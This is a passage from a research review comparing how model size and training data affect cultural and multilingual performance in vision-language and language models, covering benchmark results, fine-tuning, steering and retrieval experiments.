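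In the same tests, larger models widen the gap between common and rare languages when trained on 1 billion pairs. The average error in the seven rare languages is 27.6 points higher than in the others for the smallest model and 33.2 points higher for the largest. With 100 billion pairs, the gap grows only from 27.6 points to 29.1. More data in every language seems to let the rare ones benefit from larger models too.

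A newer experiment also found a wider gap between languages in a larger model. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tests two sizes of a multilingual encoder, measuring how much the parts of a picture each picks out for prompts in other languages overlap with those it picks out for English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in overlap between widely used languages and three rarer ones was 0.114 in the smaller model and 0.143 in the larger. Overlap was lower in the larger model for Basque and Luxembourgish, but higher for Arabic and Chinese. The two models differ in more than size, and agreement with English is not quite the same as accuracy.

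### Rich and poor households

Dollar Street records each household's income, so researchers can check whether a model recognises a stove in a poor home as well as in a rich one. According to Pouget and colleagues, Richards and others had argued in 2023, before these experiments, that models were improving much more slowly on photographs from around the world than on ImageNet.

With 100 billion pairs, the gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest households grows with model size, from 29.0 to 30.4 to 32.1 points. The largest model recognises 34.1 percent of the objects in the poorest homes, 2.1 points more than the smallest model. In the richest homes it recognises 66.1 percent, 5.1 points more than the smallest.

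This is weak evidence that size widens the gap. Judging from the published scores, each income group has about 1,080 photographs, so each gap has a standard error of about 2 points. With 1 billion pairs, the gap shows no steady trend as size increases (32.5, 29.7 and 32.2 points). It also doesn't grow across the four sizes of SigLIP 2, which Tschannen and colleagues trained on the same data with nearly the same procedure. From 86 million to a billion parameters, the gaps were 29.7, 31.1, 28.4 and 28.1 points. Larger models evidently don't close the gap much, but they may not widen it either.

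On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions shrinks from 4.4 points in the smallest model to 2.7 in the largest. Both models recognise most of these objects, and the gap shrinks mainly because the largest model makes fewer mistakes in every region. Its error rate on African photographs is no better relative to its error rate on European ones. The smallest model makes 1.65 times as many errors on African photographs as on European ones, and the largest makes 1.71 times as many.

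### What filters remove

Developers usually filter web data before training, removing image-text pairs that don't seem to match and often those whose text isn't in English. Pouget and colleagues tested the language filter on the smallest models. Training only on English pairs gave the best ImageNet score, 70.4 percent, compared with 66.8 for worldwide data, but it lowered accuracy on the Dollar Street location test from 21.5 to 17.5 percent. Models trained on English sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, for example confusing the Milad Tower in Iran with the CN Tower in Canada.

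The English filter also widened the income gap, which was 32.5 points with English data and 27.4 with worldwide data that had its text machine-translated into English. This difference is larger than any that model size produced in Wang and colleagues' models, and the number of parameters stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues tested quality filters by training the middle-sized model on different sets of 5 billion pairs. One set was an unfiltered sample of English pairs, and another contained the English pairs that matched best according to an existing encoder, OpenAI's CLIP. The CLIP filter lowered the ImageNet error slightly, from 24.3 to 23.9 percent, but raised the location error on Dollar Street from 72.5 to 82.8 percent. With this filter, the middle-sized model did worse than the smallest model trained on unfiltered data from around the world. A second filter, which the researchers trained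 themselves on web data, raised the location error to 87.8 percent.

These filters favor English text because the encoders behind them work best in English. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, found that English made up about a third of a raw web sample but most of the pairs that a filter rated highest. When they translated all the text into English before filtering, many more pictures with originally non-English text passed the filter. The resulting model, with the same design and compute, was on average 4.2 points more accurate on GeoDE and 5.5 points more accurate on photographs from Africa.

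Differences in data can make up for a large difference in model size. At its lowest resolution, the largest SigLIP 2 encoder, which has a billion parameters, correctly guessed the country for 37.6 percent of the Dollar Street photographs. Tschannen and colleagues took 90 percent of its training pairs from English web pages. The 300-million-parameter encoder from Wang and colleagues scored 36.1 percent after a similar amount of training on 10 billion unfiltered pairs. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different training methods, and Wang and colleagues also trained on page titles, which may mention places.

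### Worldwide data at two sizes

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested, in *Meta CLIP 2*, whether data from other languages makes a model worse in English, and whether the effect depends on model size. They trained encoders on English image-text pairs alone or on pairs in more than 300 languages. Meta's project page (2025) gives each model's ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Image encoder | Training data | Examples seen (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
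|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (smaller) | English | 13 | 79.5 |
| ViT-L/14 (smaller) | worldwide | 29 | 78.8 |
| ViT-H/14 (larger) | English | 13 | 80.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (larger) | worldwide | 13 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H/14 (larger) | worldwide | 29 | 81.3 |

Adding worldwide data lowers the smaller model's English score by 0.7 points, even though the model sees as many English examples as before, but raises the larger model's score by 0.9. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn from all the languages at once. This is good evidence that increasing model size can remove a conflict between languages, although the experiment compares only two sizes and the differences are less than a point.

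Increasing model size was not enough without more training. When the larger model was trained on only 13 billion examples from around the world, less than half of them in English, its English score fell by 0.9 points.

The benefit for cultural knowledge came mostly from the data. For the larger model, switching from 13 billion English examples to the same number of worldwide examples raised accuracy on a test of landmarks around the world from 52.8 to 65.8 percent. The switch did not improve recognition of household objects on Dollar Street. Size had a smaller effect on the CVQA benchmark. With worldwide data and questions in local languages, the smaller model scored 55.1 percent and the larger one 57.4 percent.

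### From encoders to descriptions

These models only match pictures with text or labels, while Sabir and colleagues' claim is about what a model writes. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing that claim by building their middle-sized encoders into PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, training it further and scoring its captions in 36 languages. The scores were 37.9, 36.9 and 38.0 with encoders trained on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, respectively. The scores varied about as little when the further training also adjusted the encoder, and results on other tasks didn't consistently improve with more data either.

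Encoder size made little difference in a similar test. When Tschannen and colleagues replaced a 300-million-parameter encoder with a 400-million-parameter one, the average caption score in 35 languages other than English rose from 39.7 to 40.1. But the increase in size was small, and they did not change the part of the model that writes the text.

An encoder may well distinguish a Japanese kitchen from an American one, but the language model attached to it determines how the caption begins. The language model probably affects whether the style is holistic or analytic more than the encoder does, but neither team varied the language model's size in these tests.

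## Training experiments that change the language mix at a fixed size

In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) paired the same image encoder with two different language models, Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese company Baichuan's Baichuan 2. Both language models have 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text. Llama 2's text was about 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of the two. If Baichuan 2 does better on Chinese material, parameter count can't be the reason.

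### Six variants and three tests

Ananthram and colleagues turned each of the two language models into a vision-language model by connecting it to OpenAI's CLIP encoder and training the combination on about 595,000 captioned pictures and 158,000 examples of instructions with responses. They did this once with English text, once with a Chinese machine translation of it and once with half of each, which gave six variants.

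In the first test, the model identifies the object in a Dollar Street photograph. In the second, it answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. In the third, it chooses which of eight emotions a work of art evokes, and its answer is compared with the choice of English-speaking or Chinese-speaking viewers. This test includes only works on which at least three of five viewers agreed. Some of these works evoked a positive emotion in one group and a negative one in the other.

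For each test, the researchers calculated

bias ratio = Western score / East Asian score

The ratio is a model's score on the Western questions divided by its score on the questions about China, so a ratio of 1 means it does equally well on both. When asked in Chinese, the Llama 2 variant answered 51.0 percent of the Western questions and 34.1 percent of the questions about China correctly, a ratio of 1.50. The Baichuan 2 variant scored 55.5 and 47.6 percent, a ratio of 1.17. Most of the improvement came from the questions about China, where the Baichuan 2 variant scored 13.5 points higher than the Llama 2 variant, which was only 9 points above guessing.

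Most of the Western questions come from a different benchmark than the East Asian ones, so part of any gap may be a difference in difficulty, and a ratio of 1 is not necessarily the right target. The ratio is still a fair way to compare two models on the same questions, but it can improve because a model gets worse. Qwen-VL, an existing model, went from 1.15 to 0.95 on objects when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, but its accuracy on Chinese homes fell from 60.8 to 54.1 percent.

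### Results with Chinese and English prompts

The table gives the bias ratios for the variants whose image training used the same language as the prompt. The first two rows compare mainly English-speaking countries with China.

| Test | Llama 2, English prompt | Baichuan 2, English prompt | Llama 2, Chinese prompt | Baichuan 2, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
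| Questions | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Art, all works | 2.20 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Art, opposite emotions | 3.45 | 2.71 | 2.47 | 1.23 |

With Chinese prompts, Baichuan 2 has a much lower ratio on questions and art. The difference on questions is barely significant (p = .044). When the researchers added more countries to both halves, the ratio fell from 1.29 to 1.16. They describe that drop as significant too, but their table of scores gives p = .218. The art results are much stronger, with p-values below .001.

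On works that evoked opposite emotions in Chinese and English speakers, no single answer can match both groups. With Chinese prompts, the Llama 2 variant matched the Chinese speakers 8.4 percent of the time and the Baichuan 2 variant 24.9 percent. This threefold increase, with no extra parameters, is the study's clearest result. But the Baichuan 2 variant still matched the English speakers more often, 30.6 percent of the time. A model that fully reproduced Chinese viewers' reactions when writing in Chinese would match the Chinese speakers much more often than the English speakers on these works.

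The gains with English prompts are smaller and less reliable. The ratio falls significantly on all the art, from 2.20 to 1.98, but its drop from 3.45 to 2.71 on the works with opposite emotions is not significant (p = .081). Among the variants with bilingual image training, Baichuan 2 has a higher ratio than Llama 2, at 5.51 compared with 4.39. The claim that a bilingual language model is less biased even in English therefore depends on how the image training was done.

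The choice of language model made no significant difference on objects. Objects such as toothbrushes are the same in both countries, so training on Chinese text may add little. With Baichuan 2, Chinese prompts actually raised the ratio on objects from 1.07 to 1.19 (p = .035).

### When adding Chinese did not help

Before building their own variants, Ananthram and colleagues tested existing models, five of them in both languages. They ran each of those five on two versions of three tasks, which gave 30 comparisons between the languages. Switching to Chinese prompts lowered the bias ratio in 15 of the 30, about what chance would produce. One of those 15 results is meaningless because the model named only 0.4 percent of the objects correctly in Chinese. Prompting in a culture's language evidently does little by itself to reduce the bias.

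The bilingual variants suggest why, and they are the best for this comparison because the same trained model answers in both languages. On questions, switching from English to Chinese raised the ratio from 1.44 to 1.59 with Llama 2 but lowered it from 1.48 to 1.20 with Baichuan 2. On the works with opposite emotions, switching lowered the ratio from 4.39 to 2.12 with Llama 2 and from 5.51 to 1.19 with Baichuan 2. The prompt seems to work much better when the language model has already been trained on a lot of Chinese.

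Adding Chinese later, during image training, raised the Baichuan 2 ratio on the works with opposite emotions from 2.71 to 5.50 when the prompts were in English. Ananthram and colleagues interpret this as a closer tie between each language and its speakers' point of view. The scores don't support that reading for English, because the model's agreement with English speakers fell slightly, from 24.1 to 22.1 percent. The ratio rose because agreement with Chinese speakers fell by more than half, from 8.9 to 4.0 percent.

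They conclude that multilingual image training cannot replace a language model that has read a lot of Chinese. Their experiment shows this only for machine-translated text. Captions by native speakers might help more, since Buettner and Kovashka got different results from native German captions than from translated ones.

### Looking at the hidden states

To find out why the two language models behaved differently, the researchers looked inside them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers to see which tokens they are closest to.

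Ananthram and colleagues did this for the works with opposite emotions and counted the words with a probability above 40 percent. At layer 26, the Llama 2 variant trained to answer in Chinese produced 46,590 English words and no Chinese ones, although its answers were in fluent Chinese. The Baichuan 2 variant produced 17,342 English and 10,140 Chinese words at the same layer.

Part of this contrast may come from the models' vocabularies. Llama 2's has 32,000 tokens and Baichuan 2's has 125,000. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, 2024) note that Llama 2 represents the character for "cat" as three byte codes that mean nothing separately. A count of recognisable words would probably miss characters stored this way.

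A second measure is less affected by this problem. The researchers compared the decoded words with the reasons viewers had given for their choice of emotion. With English prompts, nearly all the words were English in both models. At layer 26, the words were more similar to the English speakers' reasons than to the Chinese speakers', by a factor of 1.36 for Llama 2 and 1.21 for Baichuan 2. Baichuan 2's associations therefore leaned somewhat less towards those of English speakers than Llama 2's did.

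In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found much the same for Japanese. They compared three text-only models with 13 billion parameters each, using a version of the method that calculates the probability of a whole word even when it takes several tokens. Llama 2 passed through English before reaching a Japanese answer. LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese, mostly used Japanese throughout. Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training on mainly Japanese text, used both.

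In one example, Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2's intermediate layers favoured September, when school starts in the United States, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. September appeared in just one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. This is only one question. Llama 2 also answered it correctly, so an American association inside a model does not necessarily affect what it writes. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applied the logit lens to Qwen-3 and Swallow, describes the method as "suggestive rather than causal evidence".

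### Whether the language mix is the cause

Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 have similar designs but differ in more than their mix of languages. Neither company has published what its training text contained beyond the languages, and each tuned its model on its own examples and human ratings. Baichuan 2's developers might have collected better material about art. The results are good evidence that something other than size matters. Training exposure is the most plausible candidate, but the results don't prove that it caused the difference.

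In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used a much cleaner design, though with tiny text-only models. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with the same architecture, vocabulary and procedure. Some learned only English, and others learned English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese. The researchers aligned the models' hidden states using 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell between pairs of opposites. For example, a wedding dress might be closer to white in one model and closer to red in another.

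In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the English concepts more than changing the random starting values did. This held even when both models had seen the same amount of English. The result supports the idea that Chinese text can change a model's associations even in English. However, the researchers did not test whether the concepts moved towards the associations that speakers of the second language have.

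Neither study varied size. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did, and asked how much a model learns about a fact in one language from reading it in another. They mixed 2,048 invented facts into the training text, each appearing up to 1,000 times in either language, and fitted the formula

accuracy in language A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

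where N_A and N_B are the number of times the fact appeared in each language. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of reading the fact in language B, compared with reading it in A.

In a model with 360 million parameters, seeing a fact once in English helped only 0.9 percent as much with a question in Arabic, or the reverse, as seeing it once in the language of the question. The fact therefore had to appear about 110 times in the other language to help as much. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent, or about 17 appearances, but the larger model had also trained on more text, so size may not explain the whole difference. Even with this improvement, a model trained on text about Japan that was mostly in English would be at a large disadvantage when answering in Japanese.

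Gaber and colleagues traced much of the problem to vocabulary. They trained models of two sizes on two copies of English that were identical except that every word had a different token in each copy. Almost nothing transferred between the copies at either size. When each pair of matching tokens shared half of its representation, the value of the other copy rose to 82.7 percent. Sharing representations therefore largely removed a barrier that remained in the larger model.

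### Japanese and Basque models at several sizes

To compare the effects of size and exposure directly, researchers need models of several sizes, each with and without extra training in a particular language. Fujii and colleagues built such a set for Japanese, called Swallow, by training the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, 90 percent of them Japanese. This added only 5 percent to the text Llama 2 had already seen. The Basque models in *Latxa* (2024) also start from these three sizes of Llama 2.

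The Japanese scores in the table are out of 100, for open questions asked in Japanese on topics that include Japanese history, geography and society. The Basque scores are the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about Basque culture, asked in Basque, and come from *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024). Guessing would get a third of the Basque questions right.

| Parameters (billions) | Japan, Llama 2 | Japan, Swallow | Basque culture, Llama 2 | Basque culture, Latxa |
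|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.1 | 59.7 | 34.9 | 49.5 |
| 13 | 41.7 | 64.0 | 34.1 | 60.2 |
| 70 | 52.6 | 69.6 | 37.4 | 64.9 |

In both languages, the smallest model with local training beat a model ten times its size without it. A modest amount of the right text improved knowledge of a culture more than an additional 63 billion parameters did.

Larger models still score higher, but how much higher depends on how well their training data covers the culture. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.5 points on Basque culture without extra training in Basque, and 15.4 points with it. The original Llama 2's score on general-knowledge questions in Basque rose from 37.1 to 54.2 percent with size, so the larger version did read Basque better but still lacked the local facts. On the Japanese questions, size adds more before the extra training (18.5 points) than after it (9.9 points). Llama 2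 had probably seen enough about Japan for a larger version to retain more of it.

Training in Basque also improved English answers about Basque culture by 6 to 13 points, which seems inconsistent with the limited transfer that Gaber and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Basque and English share an alphabet, so the names of towns and people often look the same in both, which is much less true of Japanese and English.

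Other abilities depend more on size. On a Japanese test of common sense, Llama 2's score rose from 38.5 percent at 7 billion parameters to 86.9 percent at 70 billion, while Japanese training added only 7 to 10 points at each size. Whether the claim about captions holds could therefore depend on which ability descriptive style resembles. If it is like knowing Japanese history, a small model with Japanese training should do well, but if it is like common sense, the larger model should do better.

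Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, found the same division across 35 models and 19 benchmarks. They used a statistical method to find groups of tests on which models' scores rise and fall together. One group included most tests in both languages and reflected general ability. Another contained mainly questions about Japan and translation from English into Japanese.

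They then estimated the compute spent on each language by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens it was trained on in that language. Scores on the Japanese group had a correlation of 0.779 with Japanese compute, but only 0.164 with English compute and 0.186 with total compute. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Swallow, with about 102 billion Japanese tokens, received five times as much Japanese compute as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with an estimated 2 billion. The measure combines size and exposure, so the correlation can't separate their effects. But the number of Japanese tokens varied far more between these models than the number of parameters did, so exposure probably accounts for most of the correlation.

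All of these regional models, including the newest Japanese pair, handle only text, so they are poorly suited to the question about captions. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes that pair, one with 8.6 billion parameters and one with 32.1 billion, each trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model with only 3.8 billion active parameters, so the two differ in design as well as size.

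Llama 2 and Swallow would make a better test, even though they are old. Researchers could connect all six models to the same image encoder, give them the same image training and have them describe the same pictures in Japanese and English. VILA-JP already shows that a Japanese language model can be adapted in this way, and each of Ananthram and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter variants took less than a day to train on four graphics processors. If the language shift grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters in both series, Sabir and colleagues' claim would have much stronger support. If it grew mainly from Llama 2 to Swallow at each size, the training text would be the better explanation.

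## Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to a larger model

Training a model on billions of extra tokens is expensive, so most researchers who want a more culturally accurate model start with a finished one and change the prompt or fine-tune it. In *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 375 papers on culture and language technology. They found that more than 70 systems rely on prompting and that fine-tuning on example answers was by far the most common kind of training.

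Prompting and fine-tuning can also show why small models do worse. If a small model answers correctly as soon as the prompt mentions Japan, it had already learned the answer, and the problem was elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it has learned. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can also teach the model new things. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about a culture, so a big improvement suggests that the knowledge was already there, but after twenty million examples the model could have learned it from the fine-tuning. Either way, a small model that catches up had enough parameters for the task.

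### Naming the country

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how common such failures are in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here", has an American answer and a local one. They compared local-language questions that named no country with English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Russia".

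Models chose the local answer far more often when the prompt named the country than when only the prompt's language indicated it. The difference was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 22 points with 27 billion. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 points with 8 billion and 20 with 70 billion. Larger models therefore seem better at inferring the country from the language alone, which a model must also do to change its style when it writes captions in Japanese. But the smaller models' larger gap may partly reflect weaker Turkish or Bengali, since the questions that named a country were in English.

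Averaged over five countries, including the United States, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose the local answer 59 percent of the time when the country wasn't named and 89 percent when it was. The model had learned many of the answers, and a test without the country's name would badly understate this. The result doesn't show that the model knows these countries well, because guessing would give 50 percent and choosing Sergey over George for Russia takes little knowledge.

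Naming the country also made the models' writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories and measured how similar the versions were. Similarity rose in all five models (from 0.337 to 0.368 in the smaller Gemma), and a judge model rated the stories as more stereotypical. A prompt that mentions Japan might likewise make a small model's captions more holistic than those of Japanese speakers.

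### Steering without a prompt

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma where the local answer emerges. While the model processed an English question, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from the Russian version of the question. Replacing it at a layer between about 23 and 30 made the local answer more likely. Hidden states from questions that named a country had a stronger effect at the same layers. The language of a question and the name of a country therefore seem to activate the same associations, though language activates them more weakly.

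This suggested a way to get local answers without naming the country. The researchers calculated

v = average hidden state with the country named − average hidden state without it

and added a multiple of v to the model's hidden states as it answered. The table gives the percentage of local answers from the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | No country named | Steered with v | Country named |
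|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43 | 80 | 100 |
| First names | 61 | 74 | 91 |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 56 | 61 | 79 |
| CulturalBench | 75 | 77 | 86 |

On cities, steering recovers about two thirds of the benefit of naming the country, but on CulturalBench, a set of human-written questions about customs and everyday life, it recovers only about a sixth. Steering also keeps the stories nearly as varied as they are when no country is named.

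The effect carried over to other tasks and cultures. A version of v calculated only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43 to 67 percent. A version averaged over the other countries raised Turkey's score from 56 to 68 percent. In these tests, one of the two options was always American. The improvement was similar when the options came from several different countries, which makes it less likely that the vector simply pushes the model away from American answers.

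### Recognising a culture and acting on it

A model can also infer where a user is from and then fail to use that information in its answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests this with 3,672 short conversations about pictures. The user might mention a French shop or give a phone number in the French format, then ask what temperature a thermometer shows. The answer counts as correct if it uses the unit common in the user's country, regardless of the number. The questions cover temperature, distance, speed, room size and price across ten countries.

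The best model in each family correctly named the user's country about 80 percent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. These models' choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars when it had no clues.

Translating the questions did not fully solve the problem either. Miao and colleagues put the questions about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, which made the user's country obvious to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. When the conversation contained no other clue to the country, the model still answered in dollars 29 percent of the time.

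When told to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models (Qwen3-VL-32B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) improved and chose units about as well as they identified countries. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still lagged behind. In its written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B explicitly used the user's nationality to choose the unit 93 percent of the time, while the two smaller Gemma models did so 37 and 3 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL did so 97 percent of the time with 32 billion parameters and 71 percent with 8 billion. These figures come from a keyword search, which misses reasoning that connects nationality to unit without a word such as "so" or "therefore".

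This result is some of the better evidence for Sabir and colleagues' view that larger models generalise better. The small models failed to combine two facts, even with instructions. They probably had the facts, since which countries use Celsius is common knowledge that takes up very little capacity. Miao and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, so a few hundred worked examples might still teach the small models to combine them.

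Miao and colleagues also tested vaguer expressions, which have no single correct answer and are closer to a matter of style. They showed pictures of clocks and asked whether the time was, for example, afternoon, evening or night, which people in different countries judge differently. One clue about the user's country changed an answer by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the answer hardly varied by country. Similarly, GPT-4o's captions for the photographs of Japan became more holistic in Spanish as well as in Japanese.

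### Tuning a small Llama

Zhang and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion one on Arabic comments but not on Bengali ones. They also tried to improve both models with a method called CultureManager. GPT-4o writes search queries about a culture and a task, such as recognising hate speech. A program uses them to collect web pages, which GPT-4o turns into about 1,000 labelled examples per culture. The researchers use these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each culture and leave the rest of the model unchanged. When a comment comes in, the model first classifies it by culture and then applies that culture's adapter.

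The table gives average F1 scores on the two tasks in each language. The prompt in the second and fifth rows explains how anthropologists compare cultures.

| Model | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with prompt | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CultureManager | 57.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with prompt | 67.2 | 18.2 |
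| Llama 3.3 70B with CultureManager | 67.6 | 50.7 |

In Arabic, CultureManager closes about three quarters of the gap between the small model and the untuned large one. The prompt does almost as well without any training, so most of the original gap arose because earlier prompting didn't draw out what the small model could already do. On offensive language alone, the prompt raised the small model's score from 38.7 to 76.2, close to the large model's 76.9. In Bengali, the tuned small model easily beats the untuned large one, but the small model was already ahead before tuning. When both are tuned, they score about the same.

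But prompts are unreliable. The same prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score on true-or-false questions about customs in five countries from 42 to 32, while CultureManager raised it to 60. These questions depend more on facts, which general advice about comparing cultures does not provide.

CultureManager's gains are weak evidence of improvement on other tasks, because its examples imitate the format of the test. Tuning on answers to the World Values Survey is a better test of whether gains transfer, and the results were mixed. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this tuning raised the Arabic average from 31.0 to 43.0 but lowered the Chinese average from 30.0 to 23.0. In four of the five languages, tuning on survey answers from all five cultures at once did worse than tuning on answers from a single culture. With a larger, machine-expanded set of survey questions, combining the cultures helped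 in three languages and hurt in two. If limited capacity causes this interference, it should be weaker in the larger model, but Zhang and colleagues did not report results from combined training for that model.

### Vision-language models tuned on cultural facts

Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, built a far larger dataset of 22 million questions with answers. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for people, places, foods and objects linked to 42 countries. They then used templates to turn the facts into questions in 39 languages about photographs, such as where the person in the picture was born. Larger models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, rewrote the questions to sound more natural, and vision-language models removed those that did not match their pictures.

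The researchers fine-tuned Pangea, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on 13 million of these plus 5 million multiple-choice questions. They mixed in 5.8 million of Pangea's original training examples to keep the model from losing its other skills. The table compares the tuned model, CulturalPangea, with the original and with the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

| Test | Pangea 7B | CulturalPangea 7B | Llama 3.2 11B |
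|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA (cultural questions) | 56.9 | 59.1 | 69.6 |
| MaRVL (reasoning about pictures) | 78.7 | 80.3 | 58.1 |
| ALM-Bench (cultural questions) | 59.9 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
| MERLIN (naming people and things) | 66.0 | 81.1 | 49.1 |
| XM100 (captions) | 29.7 | 36.9 | 5.8 |

CulturalPangea beats the larger Llama on four of these tests, but Pangea already did so before the cultural tuning. On CVQA, the one test where Llama was ahead, tuning narrowed the 12.7-point gap by only 2.2 points. The largest gain is on MERLIN, the test closest to the training data.

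On 17 ALM-Bench languages that were not in the tuning data, the average score rose by 3.3 points, about as much as on the whole test, with gains ranging from 11.1 points in Scots Gaelic to 0.4 in Filipino. The researchers compared CulturalPangea with the original Pangea, not with a version that had as much extra training on other subjects, so some of the improvement may come from practice with questions about pictures rather than from knowledge of culture.

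The gains also varied by topic. On ALM-Bench, accuracy rose from 64.4 to 71.8 percent for heritage but hardly changed for festivals. Nyandwi and colleagues note that their data contains facts about particular things but few social norms or implicit values. The higher caption score is more relevant to Sabir and colleagues' claim, but it doesn't show whether the captions put the background first more often.

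### Retrieval and teams of models

Another option is to leave a model unchanged and let it look things up. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on everyday knowledge in more than 30 language-region pairs. The questions come from an expanded version of BLEnD, the text benchmark behind BLEnD-Vis, and the rules prohibited training on them. In one part, systems wrote short answers to questions such as when people in a region usually eat dinner. In the other, they chose from four options.

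The top-ranked system for short answers searched a collection of cultural information and passed the results to GPT-5.2. It averaged 59.5 percent on the new questions, the same as the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. It did better in Basque (56.4 against 46.0) and Irish (48.8 against 41.0), but worse in Singaporean Tamil (51.0 against 65.2). Without a score for GPT-5.2 alone, we can't tell how much the retrieved information helped. One team that tested with and without retrieval found that it helped with cultures such as those of Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes hurt with those of the United Kingdom and the United States.

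GPT-4.1 already averaged 92.7 percent on questions with four answer options. The winning team reached 94.8 percent with GPT-5-mini by having it reason step by step, comparing its answers across regions, and having three copies debate the remaining disagreements. OpenAI has not published the size of either model. A team that studied smaller models did much worse than GPT-4.1 on short-answer questions, scoring 40.0 percent against 67.4 percent on English-language questions about France.

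These scores are rough because a short answer has to match one given by local people almost word for word. When Persian speakers checked one system's answers, they rated it 18 points higher than the automatic scoring did. Steering was also less dependable here than in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment. The team that tried it reported that its benefit depended heavily on which layer they steered and varied between regions.

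### Norms written by larger models

Larger models may be better at working out a culture's norms and at using them. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tested both abilities in three models that reason in writing before answering. They showed each model a country's most common answers to five World Values Survey questions on each of 13 topics and had it write down the norms behind them, such as that most Americans believe in life after death. The model then answered the remaining questions as someone from that country, with the norms in its prompt. Scores are out of 100 and fall as the model's answers move away from the most common human ones.

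| Model | Without norms | With its own norms |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 61.66 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 65.80 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 68.24 |

The largest model gained the most from the norms. Even with norms written by the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 67.23, a gain of 1.68 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.44 from the same norms. The larger model's advantage therefore seems to lie more in using norms than in writing them. The smallest model improved significantly with norms from either of the larger ones, so better information partly made up for its weakness.

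The 8-billion-parameter model didn't benefit in the same way. It scored 65.60 with norms from the largest model and 65.80 with its own. The smallest model may be a special case, because its developers built it from a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, which makes it a poor choice for measuring the effect of size. The largest model is also a Qwen, but the 8-billion-parameter model comes from a different family. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to reasoning ability, which is plausible, but we can't separate the effect of reasoning ability from that of size by comparing three models with such different origins.

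Small models often learn from data that large models helped produce. GPT-4o wrote the examples for CultureManager, and models with up to 72 billion parameters rewrote and checked the questions for CulturalPangea. A small model can apparently hold the resulting knowledge, but these experiments do not show that developers could have produced the training data without a large model.

### What instruction tuning does

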